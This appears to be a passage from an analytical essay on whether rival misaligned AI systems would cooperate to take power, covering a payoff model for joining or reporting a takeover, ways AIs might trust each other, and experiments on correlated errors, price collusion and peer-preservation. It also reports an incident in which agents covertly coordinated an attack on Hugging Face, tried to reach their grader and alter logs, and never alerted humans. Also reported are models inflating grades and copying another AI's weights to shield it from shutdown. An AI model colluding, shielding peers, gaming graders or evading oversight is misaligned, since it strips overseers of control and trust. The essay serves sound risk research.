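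The essay's main argument is that powerful parties often combine against weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other more easily. In its example, a tribe tries to exploit the hatred between two industrial nations by offering to help one of them trap the other. The tribe's envoys meet each side occasionally, while the two nations' representatives talk constantly, understand each other's hints and have other business to settle. Each nation soon learns about the tribe's offers. The intended victim can then make a better offer, and the two nations agree to cheat the tribe.

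AI systems might have a similar advantage if they could exchange proposals thousands of times faster than people can read them, or hide messages in ordinary text. But they wouldn't have it automatically, because developers train them to communicate with people and can restrict how they communicate with each other. Two AIs from competing companies might also lack anything like the embassies and long shared history that the two nations in the story have.

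Instances of one model may not need to negotiate, because if they all pursue the same outcome, they have nothing to divide. Even instances that would normally behave well might go wrong together. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review by the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that when one instance becomes misaligned during a task, others are likely to follow. This is a good reason to monitor a model with a different one, preferably from another developer.

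The Spanish conquest of the Americas suggests that invaders can succeed without cooperating very well. In 1520, Hernán Cortés left the Aztec capital to fight a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He won, recruited many of the defeated soldiers and then conquered the Aztecs with the help of a much larger army of indigenous allies. In Peru, the factions of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro fought a civil war during the conquest.

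The people who helped Cortés had understandable reasons. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were old enemies of the Aztecs. Similarly, Americans might rely on an AI they only half trust because they fear a Chinese one, and Chinese people might do the same because they fear an American one. Each group would make its own AI stronger by relying on it.

The comparison isn't perfect. The two sides had been isolated from each other, and smallpox killed huge numbers of people on one side. The Spaniards also arrived with their own weapons and leaders, whereas people build AI systems and own the data centres that run them. The British conquest of India is closer in one way, because it followed more than a century of trade. Rivalry also sometimes helps the weaker party. Siam kept its independence in the nineteenth century partly because it lay between British and French colonies, although it had to give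 up territory to both. These examples show that rivals can conquer a divided population, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Two AIs and a reward

In a hypothetical case, two misaligned systems, A and B, could defeat people only by working together. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to join the takeover or report it.

If both systems join the takeover, it has an 80% chance of success. They split the world equally if it succeeds and get nothing if it fails, so each can expect 0.8 × 50% = 40% of everything. If only one joins, people stop the plot and shut that system down. People give 10% of everything to any system that reports the plot.

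| | B joins | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A reports** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

There are two equilibria, as in Christiano's account of a revolt. If A expects B to join, it should join too, since 40 is more than 10. If it expects B to report, it should report. More generally, a system should join if

q × p × k × S > c × R.

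Here q is the chance that the other system joins, p the chance that the takeover then succeeds, k the chance that the other system keeps its side of the deal, and S the promised share. On the right-hand side, R is the reward for reporting and c is the chance that people deliver it. With the numbers above and complete trust on all sides, a system should join if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to join.

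| What changes | How likely must the other AI be to join? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | More than 25% |
| People offer 30% instead of 10% | More than 75% |
| People have only a 50% chance of paying | More than 12.5% |
| The other AI has only a 50% chance of sharing | More than 50% |
| The other AI has only a 20% chance of sharing | Even certainty isn't enough |

The last two rows cover what happens to the weaker system, B, once people are out of the way. If B expects A to take everything at that point, B's half share is worth only 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8%, so B should report the plot and accept the 10%. If A realises this, it should report the plot too. An alliance can therefore fail because one partner is too strong, even though that partner would gain the most from it.

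People might not have to offer much. An AI that could get 90% of everything it would ever want from 1% of the world's resources should prefer a guaranteed 1% to an 80% chance of half. But with the numbers above, people would have to promise an AI with unlimited ambitions more than 40% of those resources to make reporting the better choice whatever the other AI did.

The number of systems involved in a plot also matters. If 20 systems each independently have a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 are copies that make the same choice, the chance is 90%.

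The example leaves out what happens after A reports the plot. Suppose people shut B down and give A its 10%. A then has no rival and may keep growing. If it becomes strong enough to defeat people alone, the reward will only have delayed the problem. This is probably why Carlsmith calls such rewards a temporary fix.

### How could the AIs trust each other?

Researchers have suggested several ways for AIs to make k close to 1. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities, because each has private information. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for the owners to control the managers. Dai suggests merging might be much more attractive for AIs, since they could create a third AI to serve them both.

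The third AI's goal might be a weighted sum of the original goals,

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where U_A and U_B measure how well A and B achieve what they want, and w reflects A's bargaining strength. A and B could build it somewhere they could both inspect and hand over their resources a little at a time, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. B would then no longer depend on A's goodwill. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that this kind of merger could let AIs cooperate more cheaply than humans do, and on a larger scale.

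They might also read each other's code. If A could see from B's program that B would keep its promise, they wouldn't need a court to enforce it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a third possibility, that very intelligent systems would reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices. Someone dealing with an exact copy of herself has good reason to cooperate, because the copy will presumably decide the same way. The essay extends this to systems from different developers, arguing that better reasoners should converge on the same methods.

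Systems built from neural networks probably could not do any of this soon. Merging two goals is simple when each is a formula, but a neural network's goals, if it has any stable ones, are somewhere in billions of learned numbers. Inspecting those numbers may give only indirect evidence of the goals, as a brain scan does of a person's intentions. One AI could run a copy of another to see how it behaves, but the copy might realise it was being tested, a problem human developers also face. Two systems can both reason very well without being similar enough for one to predict what the other will do about a secret deal, though such prediction is much more plausible between exact copies.

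The essay replies that superintelligences would probably have solved the alignment problem for themselves, so they could write down their goals and build a successor that shared them. That may be right, but the argument then applies only to very advanced systems, and an alliance between earlier ones would need some other basis. An AI that had solved alignment could also give people the solution in exchange for a reward, although, according to the essay, people probably could not tell a real solution from a fake.

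AI Futures Project describes a cruder way for AIs to cooperate, which doesn't require them to read each other's minds. In its scenario, two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, spread hundreds of thousands of instances throughout the same company. Neither can seize power without the other, so both keep cooperating. This method seems more plausible for systems built from neural networks, but the cooperation lasts only while they need each other.

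Better ways of making promises could also break up alliances. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make binding commitments that humans can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments can make extortion and brinkmanship easier, as well as cooperation. If each of two AIs irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 60% of the proceeds, they will fight.

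### Could people make a better offer?

People have some advantages when they bargain with AIs, such as courts, contracts and a reputation for sometimes keeping their word. An AI plotting a takeover asks its partners to trust it while it betrays its makers, and revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning. A system that reported a plot could also be useful to people afterwards.

But a promise from one company or government might not bind the next. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that bargaining between humans and AI is especially likely to fail. It is hard to measure what AIs can do or understand how they work, and humans and AIs may interpret the same information differently. Each side would also find it hard to commit to a deal. The first two problems might also affect bargaining between AIs, unless the AIs are much better than people at understanding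 neural networks.

Legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed that governments give AIs the right to make contracts and own property. This would raise c in the example, because an AI could sue if people refused to pay. Mohseni answers that such rights support trade only while the AI gains more from continuing to trade than from breaking the deal, and that an AI that no longer needed people would gain almost nothing from trading with them.

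The payoff example suggests why Carlsmith, in his replies to Aschenbrenner, was reassured by expecting complicated bargaining rather than a single AI bloc. As long as a takeover might fail, some AIs may prefer what people can offer, and those that would do badly in an alliance have the most reason to talk to people. This is less reassuring as p, the chance that a takeover succeeds, approaches 1 and the AIs find ways to guarantee each other's share.

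In AI Futures Project's scenario, the two misaligned systems, one Chinese and one American, join forces, gain influence over several governments and acquire biological weapons. They then estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, which would give each an expected share of 5% if they split everything evenly, so they negotiate with the aligned American system instead. The Chinese system gets half of outer space, the misaligned American system gets a quarter, and the aligned system keeps Earth and the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Together they design another AI to enforce the deal. The other governments lose out, believing they are signing an ordinary arms-control treaty. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that misaligned systems can use an alliance to get better terms from people.

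People probably have to make such deals early. Suppose they now have 60 units of resources and the AIs have 40, and that further development would increase the total to 1,000. The AIs could promise people 200 and still be far better off. But once the AIs were stronger, they might have to give people only 20. If people foresee this, they will stop development and keep their 60, and both sides will miss out on the gains. Mohseni shows that a binding promise would prevent this, and thinks it is most likely to work if made while people still have leverage. A rival AI might be able to enforce the promise later, but people would then depend on how much that AI cared about them.

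## What do experiments on current AI systems show about shared failures and cooperation?

Arguments about whether rival AI systems would turn against people, separately or together, rest mostly on analogies and invented numbers. Experiments on current models can replace a little of this guesswork. Some test whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, which is relevant to correlated misalignment. Others test whether AI agents cooperate without being told to, which is relevant to active collaboration. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this research, an agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as setting a price or running code.

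### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected from random guessing among the wrong answers |
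|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same base architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company had made each model. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

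Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A good exam question often has one wrong option that tempts anyone who half understands the subject, so students who have never met will choose the same wrong answer. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how often independent models would agree, and which models and questions to count.

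Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy, which raises agreement by itself. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. A simple way to correct for this is to calculate

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

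If the two models in fact matched on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to every option.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this trend, which was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. All of the questions were multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to longer tasks.

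Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also account for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' errors to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Across ten sets of questions, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted. Part of the excess may reflect that some questions are hard for all the models, because the measure rises when two models fail on the same question and rises further when they choose the same wrong answer.

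They also wanted to know which pairs fail together. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Such programs save space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up much less space together than separately. The distance between texts x and y is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y),

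where C is the compressed size. If two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,300 bytes together, the distance is 0.3. If they take 1,900 bytes together, it is 0.9. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came only from which characters the answers used, and not from their order.

The most different fifth of pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum). Sorting pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning made almost no difference, so two models can apparently give quite different answers and still tend to fail together. Tieman and Markou leave open whether a team of deliberately different models would fail less often.

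Running more copies of one model adds very little variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents that used the same model. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4,

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents were worth about one and a half. When ten of them traded in a prediction market on 50 questions, the market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

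Shared mistakes are a problem when people use one AI to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. The average correlation between marks and similarity of mistakes was 0.84, or between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% for a more capable model from Meta.

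This probably isn't loyalty, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct whoever wrote it. But it could weaken monitoring in much the same way as loyalty would. In Mohseni's model of AIs watching each other, detection gets worse because more of the monitors are misaligned. The experiments suggest that even an aligned monitor may overlook faults it shares with the system it watches.

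Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the agreement was error. Still, the firms shut out the same people without coordinating, and Carlsmith thinks many AI systems could disempower humanity in roughly the same way.

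These studies provide only indirect evidence about correlated misalignment, because none of them measured what a model was trying to achieve. They suggest that different companies' models can end up with similar faults without the companies planning it, perhaps because the companies train on overlapping data with similar methods.

### Do AI agents fix prices?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as autonomous agents cooperating in ways people don't want. Researchers have studied collusion mostly in simulated markets, where it is easy to measure. For example, competition between two petrol stations should push prices down towards what the stations pay for petrol, so if prices stay well above that, something is stopping the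 competition.

Economists knew before language models that simple learning programs could reach high prices without being told to collude. But as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains, those programs often needed long training and competitors could exploit them, so it was unclear whether this would matter in real markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that agents based on language models don't have this limitation. In markets with a few sellers, the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small changes to apparently harmless phrases in their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. Fish and colleagues found that part of the reason for the high prices was the agents' concern about starting a price war. They got similar results in auctions.

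Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them. They did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices.

It is debatable whether such agents are actively collaborating. Each one watches the others' prices and predicts what will happen if it undercuts them. This is coordination under Carlsmith's 2025 definition, but not under a definition that requires an agreement. A clearer case came in February 2026 from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals and later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked."

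Collusion gets harder as the number of agents grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) ran markets with two to five sellers, all using the same mid-sized DeepSeek model. It ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The pattern fits a standard piece of economics. In the simplest textbook market, n sellers who keep the price high each get 1/n of the profit in every round. A seller who undercuts the others gets all of it once, and nothing afterwards because the others retaliate. If a seller values profit in the next round at d times profit in this one, keeping the price high is worthwhile only if

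(1/n) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Average rounds before lasting collusion | Lowest d at which collusion pays in the textbook market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 208 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 542 | 0.75 |
| 5 | None within 1,000 rounds | 0.80 |

This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a conspiracy of many AIs would be hard to sustain. The five sellers failed to cooperate even though they were copies of one model, so being copies doesn't guarantee cooperation when each copy pursues its own profits. But the agents could respond only through prices in a fairly simple market, and more capable models might be able to cooperate in larger groups.

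Groups of language models can also settle on a shared convention. In experiments by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, pairs of agents repeatedly chose between arbitrary labels and lost points when their choices didn't match. Whole populations eventually came to use the same label. Barrie and Törnberg suspected that the models were repeating material about such games from their training data. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues agree that this is a real concern, but argue that it doesn't rule out conventions that emerge from the interaction.

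Even if they are right, agreeing on a label is among the easiest kinds of cooperation, because no participant gains by breaking the convention. An alliance against people would be more like the pricing games, where every member could gain by cheating.

### When agents fail to cooperate

Language-model agents often do badly when cooperation would help all of them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an earlier set of experiments called GovSim, in which groups of these agents shared a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish. Most groups used it up. The paper also cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so.

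Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make AI systems more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, in public goods games. In a typical game, four players might each start with 10 coins and decide how many to put into a pot, which the organiser multiplies by 1.6 and shares equally. If everyone puts in all their coins, each player ends up with 16. But a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in, so a selfish player keeps all 10 and still takes a share of what the others contribute. The reasoning models tended to do this.

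People behave somewhat similarly. They usually contribute a lot at the start of these games and less in later rounds, unless they can punish or reward each other. AI agents may therefore also be able to cooperate if they have the right rules.

These results make a voluntary alliance of AIs look less likely. They are much less reassuring about AIs that act without coordinating, because a group of AIs that is bad at conspiring might still fail to leave anything for people.

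### Do AI systems protect each other?

In the example of two AIs deciding whether to join a takeover, a system reported its partner if the reward was high enough. But it might also be reluctant to report another AI for reasons unrelated to rewards.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In one kind of test, the model had to grade another AI's work and had information that a low grade would lead people to shut that AI down. In another, it had to clear files from a server, including the other AI's weights, the learned numbers that AI needed to run. The researchers told the model about its past dealings with the other AI but never told it to protect that AI.

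All eight models sometimes protected the other AI anyway. They inflated grades, changed the settings that would have shut it down, or copied its weights to another machine. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated before, at rates of up to 99%, but they also did it for some that had not. The 99% figure is the highest rate in the paper, so it is weak evidence of how a typical model behaves in a typical test. The models also tried harder to preserve themselves when another AI was present.

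The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model averse to harming anyone might protect people from a hostile AI, while a model that feels solidarity with other AIs might help it. Researchers can test between these explanations by putting a human employee's job at stake instead of an AI's survival. The four models tested both ways bent the rules about as much for the human as for the AI, which fits a general aversion to harm better than loyalty to other machines.

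Either way, the experiment doesn't show active collaboration, because the protected AI did nothing to bring about its protection. It does suggest people shouldn't assume one model will report another whenever the rules say it should. A reluctance to report would make it easier for a plot to survive, just as a smaller reward for reporting would.

### Large teams, with and without permission

People already use large teams of AI agents for ordinary work. In the summer of 2026, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a few days to analyse about 1,300 very long records of agents' behaviour. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested groups of sub-agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents'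 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says the agents made mistakes that a careful human researcher wouldn't have, but that the investigation would have been impossible in that time without the agents.

This is evidence that agents can divide up a large job and combine the results. People chose the job, so it isn't evidence that the agents want to act against people. It bears mainly on whether a coordinated takeover by AIs would succeed, which was Karnofsky's subject, rather than on whether they would attempt one.

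The records they were analysing are more worrying. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Without being told to, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

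OpenAI hadn't realised that many of the agents' tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. These agents started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered each other while doing so. The incident therefore looks like a shared fault followed by active collaboration, since agents with the same training, facing the same kind of problem, began to misbehave in similar ways before they had any contact.

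Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. An agent could have several motives. The system judged that 97 wanted access to the program that would grade them, or information about it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely. At least a fifth of all the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. This is relevant to correlated deception, although in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the grader, not people.

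The agents cooperated more generously than the players in the public goods games. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Other agents sometimes pressed them to do this. But the sacrifice was often small, because many of the volunteers were close to the end of their computing budgets or believed that they had already failed. In Carlsmith's terms, they got little from continuing to behave.

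The agents' organisation was impressive but uneven. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. They agreed on ways to claim a piece of work, ask others to wait or veto a plan. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead, and another complained that somebody had overwritten its work after it had asked everyone to stop. When agents began raising concerns about impersonation, at least 19 of them adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show which agent had made a promise, but not whether it would keep it.

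Agents sometimes restrained each other. When one asked for permission to email a researcher whose data it wanted, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. More often, agents used the group's behaviour to excuse their own. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

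The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. Aschenbrenner expected that conspirators would often give each other away, and hundreds of agents had the chance to do so here. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting, and some apparently saw no way to do it, so the incident doesn't show whether rivals would inform on each other if people made reporting easy and rewarded it well.

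About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so they all came from one company rather than from rivals. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain much of their behavior, but it was outside the scope of the investigation. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack. They didn't catch it misleading them, but they couldn't rule that out.

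These copies probably count as separate agents under Carlsmith's 2024 rule, since each began with its own test to pass. Their cooperation is perhaps the best evidence so far that copies of a model can work together without permission even when they don't start with exactly the same goal.

### Could the same behaviour lead to an alliance for power?

Two models can make the same mistake, such as getting the same chemistry question wrong, without sharing any aims. Even a shared fault in their aims might put models in conflict. For example, if every developer accidentally trained each of its models to keep itself running, the models might compete for computer chips.

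Shared wrong answers on tests are also an uncertain guide to how common shared misalignment would be. A developer loses little if its model gets an obscure exam question wrong, but it has strong reasons to fix a model that openly seeks power, so shared misalignment could be rarer than shared errors. This incentive would help much less with misaligned aims that didn't show up in testing, and developers who test their models in similar ways might all miss the same ones.

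Price collusion is a poor model of a takeover for different reasons. In the textbook market, prices stay high only because a seller that undercuts its rivals will face them again, and they can retaliate. Partners in a takeover may have no later round in which to punish one that cheats. The pricing agents were also doing roughly what their owners would want, since they made money for the business at its customers' expense, and they risked nothing by trying.

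The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because the agents knew they were going beyond their task. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 66 were more broadly interested in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, which would be useful for many other goals. The attack is therefore arguably a small case of misaligned power-seeking. Hadshar knew of no public example in 2023. But the agents wanted the access to pass a test, and the investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of those agents decided to wait until the service recovered, and another told the group that its stolen credential no longer worked. Agents still had access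 to some of OpenAI's own systems after that.

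## What probabilities have reviewers and forecasters given this step, and why?

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve agreed to publish their answers, which date from 2021 to 2023. Besides Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad, they included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk; and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous.

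The table sorts them by the probability they gave the disempowerment step. The "both" column gives the chance, if premises 1 to 3 are true, that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage (premise 4) and go on to disempower people. It is the product of the probabilities for those two steps.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Disempowerment step | Both | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
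| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
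| Soares | no separate figure | no separate figure | no separate figure | over 77% |

Of the eleven reviewers who rated the step separately, seven gave it a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and their median was 50%. But seven of the twelve reviewers gave a lower overall probability than his 5%, mostly because they doubted other premises. Wallace, for example, gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070.

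Soares combined several premises, giving an 85% chance that APS systems would become possible, a 95% chance that aligning them would then be difficult, and a 95% chance that catastrophe would follow. These multiply to about 77%. If the last figure covers damage, disempowerment and catastrophe together, his probability for the disempowerment step is at least 95%, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any one of them.

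The anonymous engineer gave this step 90%, but gave only a 10% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would happen in the first place. This reviewer expected warning shots and feedback from earlier failures to prevent it. If the damage happens anyway, those protections have presumably failed, so a high probability for this step makes sense. Aschenbrenner gave the step only 20%, but he thought the damage was much more likely. Out of 100 futures in which the first three premises are true, the engineer would expect people to lose their power in 9 and Aschenbrenner in 13.

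Garfinkel found it hard to judge the two premises separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic, political unrest, or a policy that slows economic growth, and he thought some of these would require much more frightening AI systems than others. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. The "both" column is close to that estimate.

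### What did the reviewers count?

The reviewers had less reason to misread the step than people who knew only the abstract of Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy's questionnaire used the full wording, including "in aggregate", and its summary of the relevant section explained that serious risks could arise even if no single actor ended up with the power. The reviewers still disagreed about which outcomes counted as disempowerment.

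Aschenbrenner wrote that his 20% mostly covered catastrophic disempowerment. He expected people to fight hard against a system with terrible goals and probably win, so he thought an AI that did take over was more likely to be only slightly misaligned. Such an AI might maximise something like GDP and neglect opera. He compared this outcome to one's least favourite political party winning an election.

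He also said that if he had counted these milder losses of power, he would have given a lower probability to premise 6, that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. If he had then put 40% on disempowerment and 25% on catastrophe, instead of 20% and 50%, his total would still be 10%, but he would appear to agree with Carlsmith about the disempowerment step. Part of the gap between their figures may therefore come from different definitions. Carlsmith didn't expect the misalignment to be slight. He thought that in most futures where people lost their power, they would have wanted to stop it and been unable to.

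Garfinkel raised the case of an AI that governs well and leaves people about as free as they are today, but resists being shut down. He wasn't sure this counted as disempowerment. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wasn't the kind he meant, as long as people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished.

Carlsmith also mentioned a case that premise 4 would not cover, in which AI systems build a separate economy and expand into space much faster than people, without causing any "damage".

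### Which of their reasons concern many systems?

Two reviewers' main objections were about how AI systems would balance one another. Aschenbrenner argued that competition would keep misaligned systems in check. Levinstein, who gave this step a 50% probability, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs.

Aschenbrenner's reason for hope could hold even if every AI is misaligned, but Levinstein's matters only if some are aligned.

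Levinstein also thought that people have advantages other than intelligence, which makes the step less likely, and that they might hand power to AI systems voluntarily. The step doesn't cover power that people mean to give away, so a reviewer who expected them to do this could give the step a low probability and still expect people to end up with very little power.

Lifland, who gave 80%, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from large numbers. He thought that focusing on avoiding catastrophe, rather than on reaching a safe state, leads people to underestimate "many actors" problems. The anonymous engineer made a point that favors a lower probability. Carlsmith had compared AI to climate change, but the engineer thought the comparison was misleading because many more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems.

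Lifland and Aschenbrenner can both be right. Having more developers makes a dangerous release more likely, but it also means other powerful systems will exist at the time, and some of those might help people against the dangerous one.

Aschenbrenner was also optimistic because he thought modern societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. He pointed out that the authorities had halted a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that in 2020 no country tried deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines faster, even though doing so could have given it a great advantage over the others. Carlsmith agreed that such caution would help, but cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make viruses more dangerous to study them, as a counterexample.

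The vaccine example is useful because every country was cautious without a treaty. With AI, though, one reckless country would be enough to cause trouble, because an escaped system could do damage anywhere. If one country had tested vaccines recklessly, most of the harm would have fallen on its own volunteers.

Several of the more pessimistic reviewers focused mainly on warning shots. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways the world could fail to get useful ones, and doubted that people would respond well to those they got. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to treat warning shots as a separate variable. Soares, much like Carlsmith, thought that only systems within a narrow range of ability could do enormous damage while people could still stop them.

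Soares's argument seems stronger for one system than for many. A thousand weak systems could together do a trillion dollars of damage, even if people could shut down any one of them in an afternoon. People would then have been warned while they could still control the systems. The warning might not help if they replaced those systems with stronger ones that had the same fault.

Open Philanthropy asked these reviewers for only one figure, so none of them gave separate probabilities for AIs that act together and AIs that don't. No later survey seems to have asked for separate figures either. Levinstein and Tarsney both answered 50%, but they might still disagree about a world of rival misaligned systems.

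### What did the superforecasters think?

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. Twenty-one took part, and Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts.

The participants first worked alone, in September 2022, and gave the disempowerment step probabilities from 0% to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. The medians were similar for AI experts (13.5%) and the others (10%). The two highest figures, 70% and 50%, came from experts who declined to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't examine their reasoning.

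Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added their own judgments. After a final round of updates in May 2023, the median probability for the step was 5%.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
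| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
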